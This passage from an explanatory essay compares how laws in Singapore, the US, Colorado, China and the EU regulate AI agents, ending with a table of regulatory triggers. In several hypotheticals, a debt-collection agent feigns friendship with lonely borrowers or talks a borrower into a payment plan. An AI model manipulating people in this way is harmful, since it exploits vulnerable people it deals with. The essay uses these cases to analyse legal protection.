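Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. This voluntary guidance asks organisations to assess and limit risks before deployment, keep people accountable, put technical controls in place and equip users to behave responsibly.

The framework grades risk by several facts that the laws above treat separately, including the field of use, access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether the agent can write as well as read, how autonomous it is, and whether its actions are reversible. Under the framework, a person should approve significant steps, particularly irreversible ones. A person would therefore approve the claims agent's refusal letters before they go out. A collection agent would need a limit on what it may agree to and perhaps a person to confirm unusual plans. The framework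 would do less to protect the applicant in a badly conducted interview, because each question is a small step that nobody would stop to approve.

Voluntary guidance can use broad and overlapping criteria because nobody faces a fine for misreading them, but a company that sells a risky agent can also ignore them. A legislator who made all these factors binding would have to decide how much each one counts, which might well lead to disputes like those over "preparatory" tasks under the AI Act. Singapore can at least revise its framework as companies learn what works, without amending a statute.

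Binding law written specifically for AI agents still seems rare. In the United States, the federal standards institute NIST started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, but such standards are voluntary. Colorado's *Chatbot Safety Act*, which also takes effect in January 2027, is binding and applies to conversational AI services open to the public. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, operators must tell users they are talking to an AI, estimate their age and prepare for signs of suicide or self-harm. The Act exempts some business-focused services, possibly including the collection agent. Even where it applies, it does not affect the terms an agent offers.

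China's internet regulator drafted rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The trigger is how the service interacts with users. A debt-collection agent that feigns friendship with lonely borrowers might meet it, but one that is merely stubborn would not.

American contract law has covered software agents for much longer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that 49 states have adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that initiates actions or responds without review by a person. Under the act, two parties' agents can form a binding contract even if no human knew the terms. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's agent can undo the mistake's effect if the agent gave no chance to correct it and the person reports it promptly and has not profited from it.

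Suppose a borrower chatting with an automated collection agent types €2,000 a month instead of €200, and the agent accepts at once without showing a summary. A rule of this kind would release her from the promise. It applies to every such program, whatever its use, technique or score, and it gives the company a reason to add a confirmation step. But it covers only typing errors, so a borrower who understood the plan and was talked into it would have no remedy under this rule.

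### Who judges, and when

| Trigger | Main example | Catches | Misses | Who judges first | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Annex III of the AI Act | Agents sold for a listed use | Unlisted uses, drift, unintended actions | Provider | Before sale |
| Form of output | New York City's Local Law 144 | Scores and rankings in hiring and promotion | Interviews that end in a transcript | Employer | Before use, with a yearly audit |
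| Effect on the person | Colorado's 2026 law | Influential outputs in seven fields, including insurance claims | Phone tariffs, freelancers, perhaps unscored interviews | Deployer | Notice before use, most duties after a bad outcome |
| No real human decision | California's privacy rules | Decisions that larger businesses leave to software | Conversations before a genuine human decision | Business | Before use |
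| Capability | AI Act duties for models with systemic risk | Dangerous abilities, whatever the use | Ordinary unfairness, many smaller models | Model developer, then the Commission | During development and afterwards |
| Authority | Proposals on permissions and autonomy | Payments, refusals, access to the web | Harm through conversation | Whoever grants the permission | At every change |
| Being an agent | Singapore's framework | Agents of every kind | Companies that choose to ignore it | Organisation using the agent | Throughout |

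Whichever trigger a law uses, a company almost always decides first whether the law covers it, but some of these judgements are easier for others to check. A regulator can read a company's brochure, and a developer's training compute leaves records. There is no record of how much weight a New York recruiter gave to a ranking unless the employer keeps one. Colorado's presumption may therefore prove more important than its definitions, because the law applies if the employer has no evidence that the recruiter looked beyond the ranking.

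The timing of the trigger matters as much. An effect on a particular person can't be known before the decision, so a law triggered by that effect can require compensation or correction but can rarely prevent the harm. A law triggered before sale can require testing, but it relies on a prediction about what customers will do. Colorado's law partly combines the two approaches. The company that uses the agent has duties because of what happened to the applicant, while the developer must supply documentation only if it marketed, configured or licensed the technology for such decisions. So if a vendor doesn't mention hiring, the office manager may have to explain a rejection without knowing how the agent reached it.
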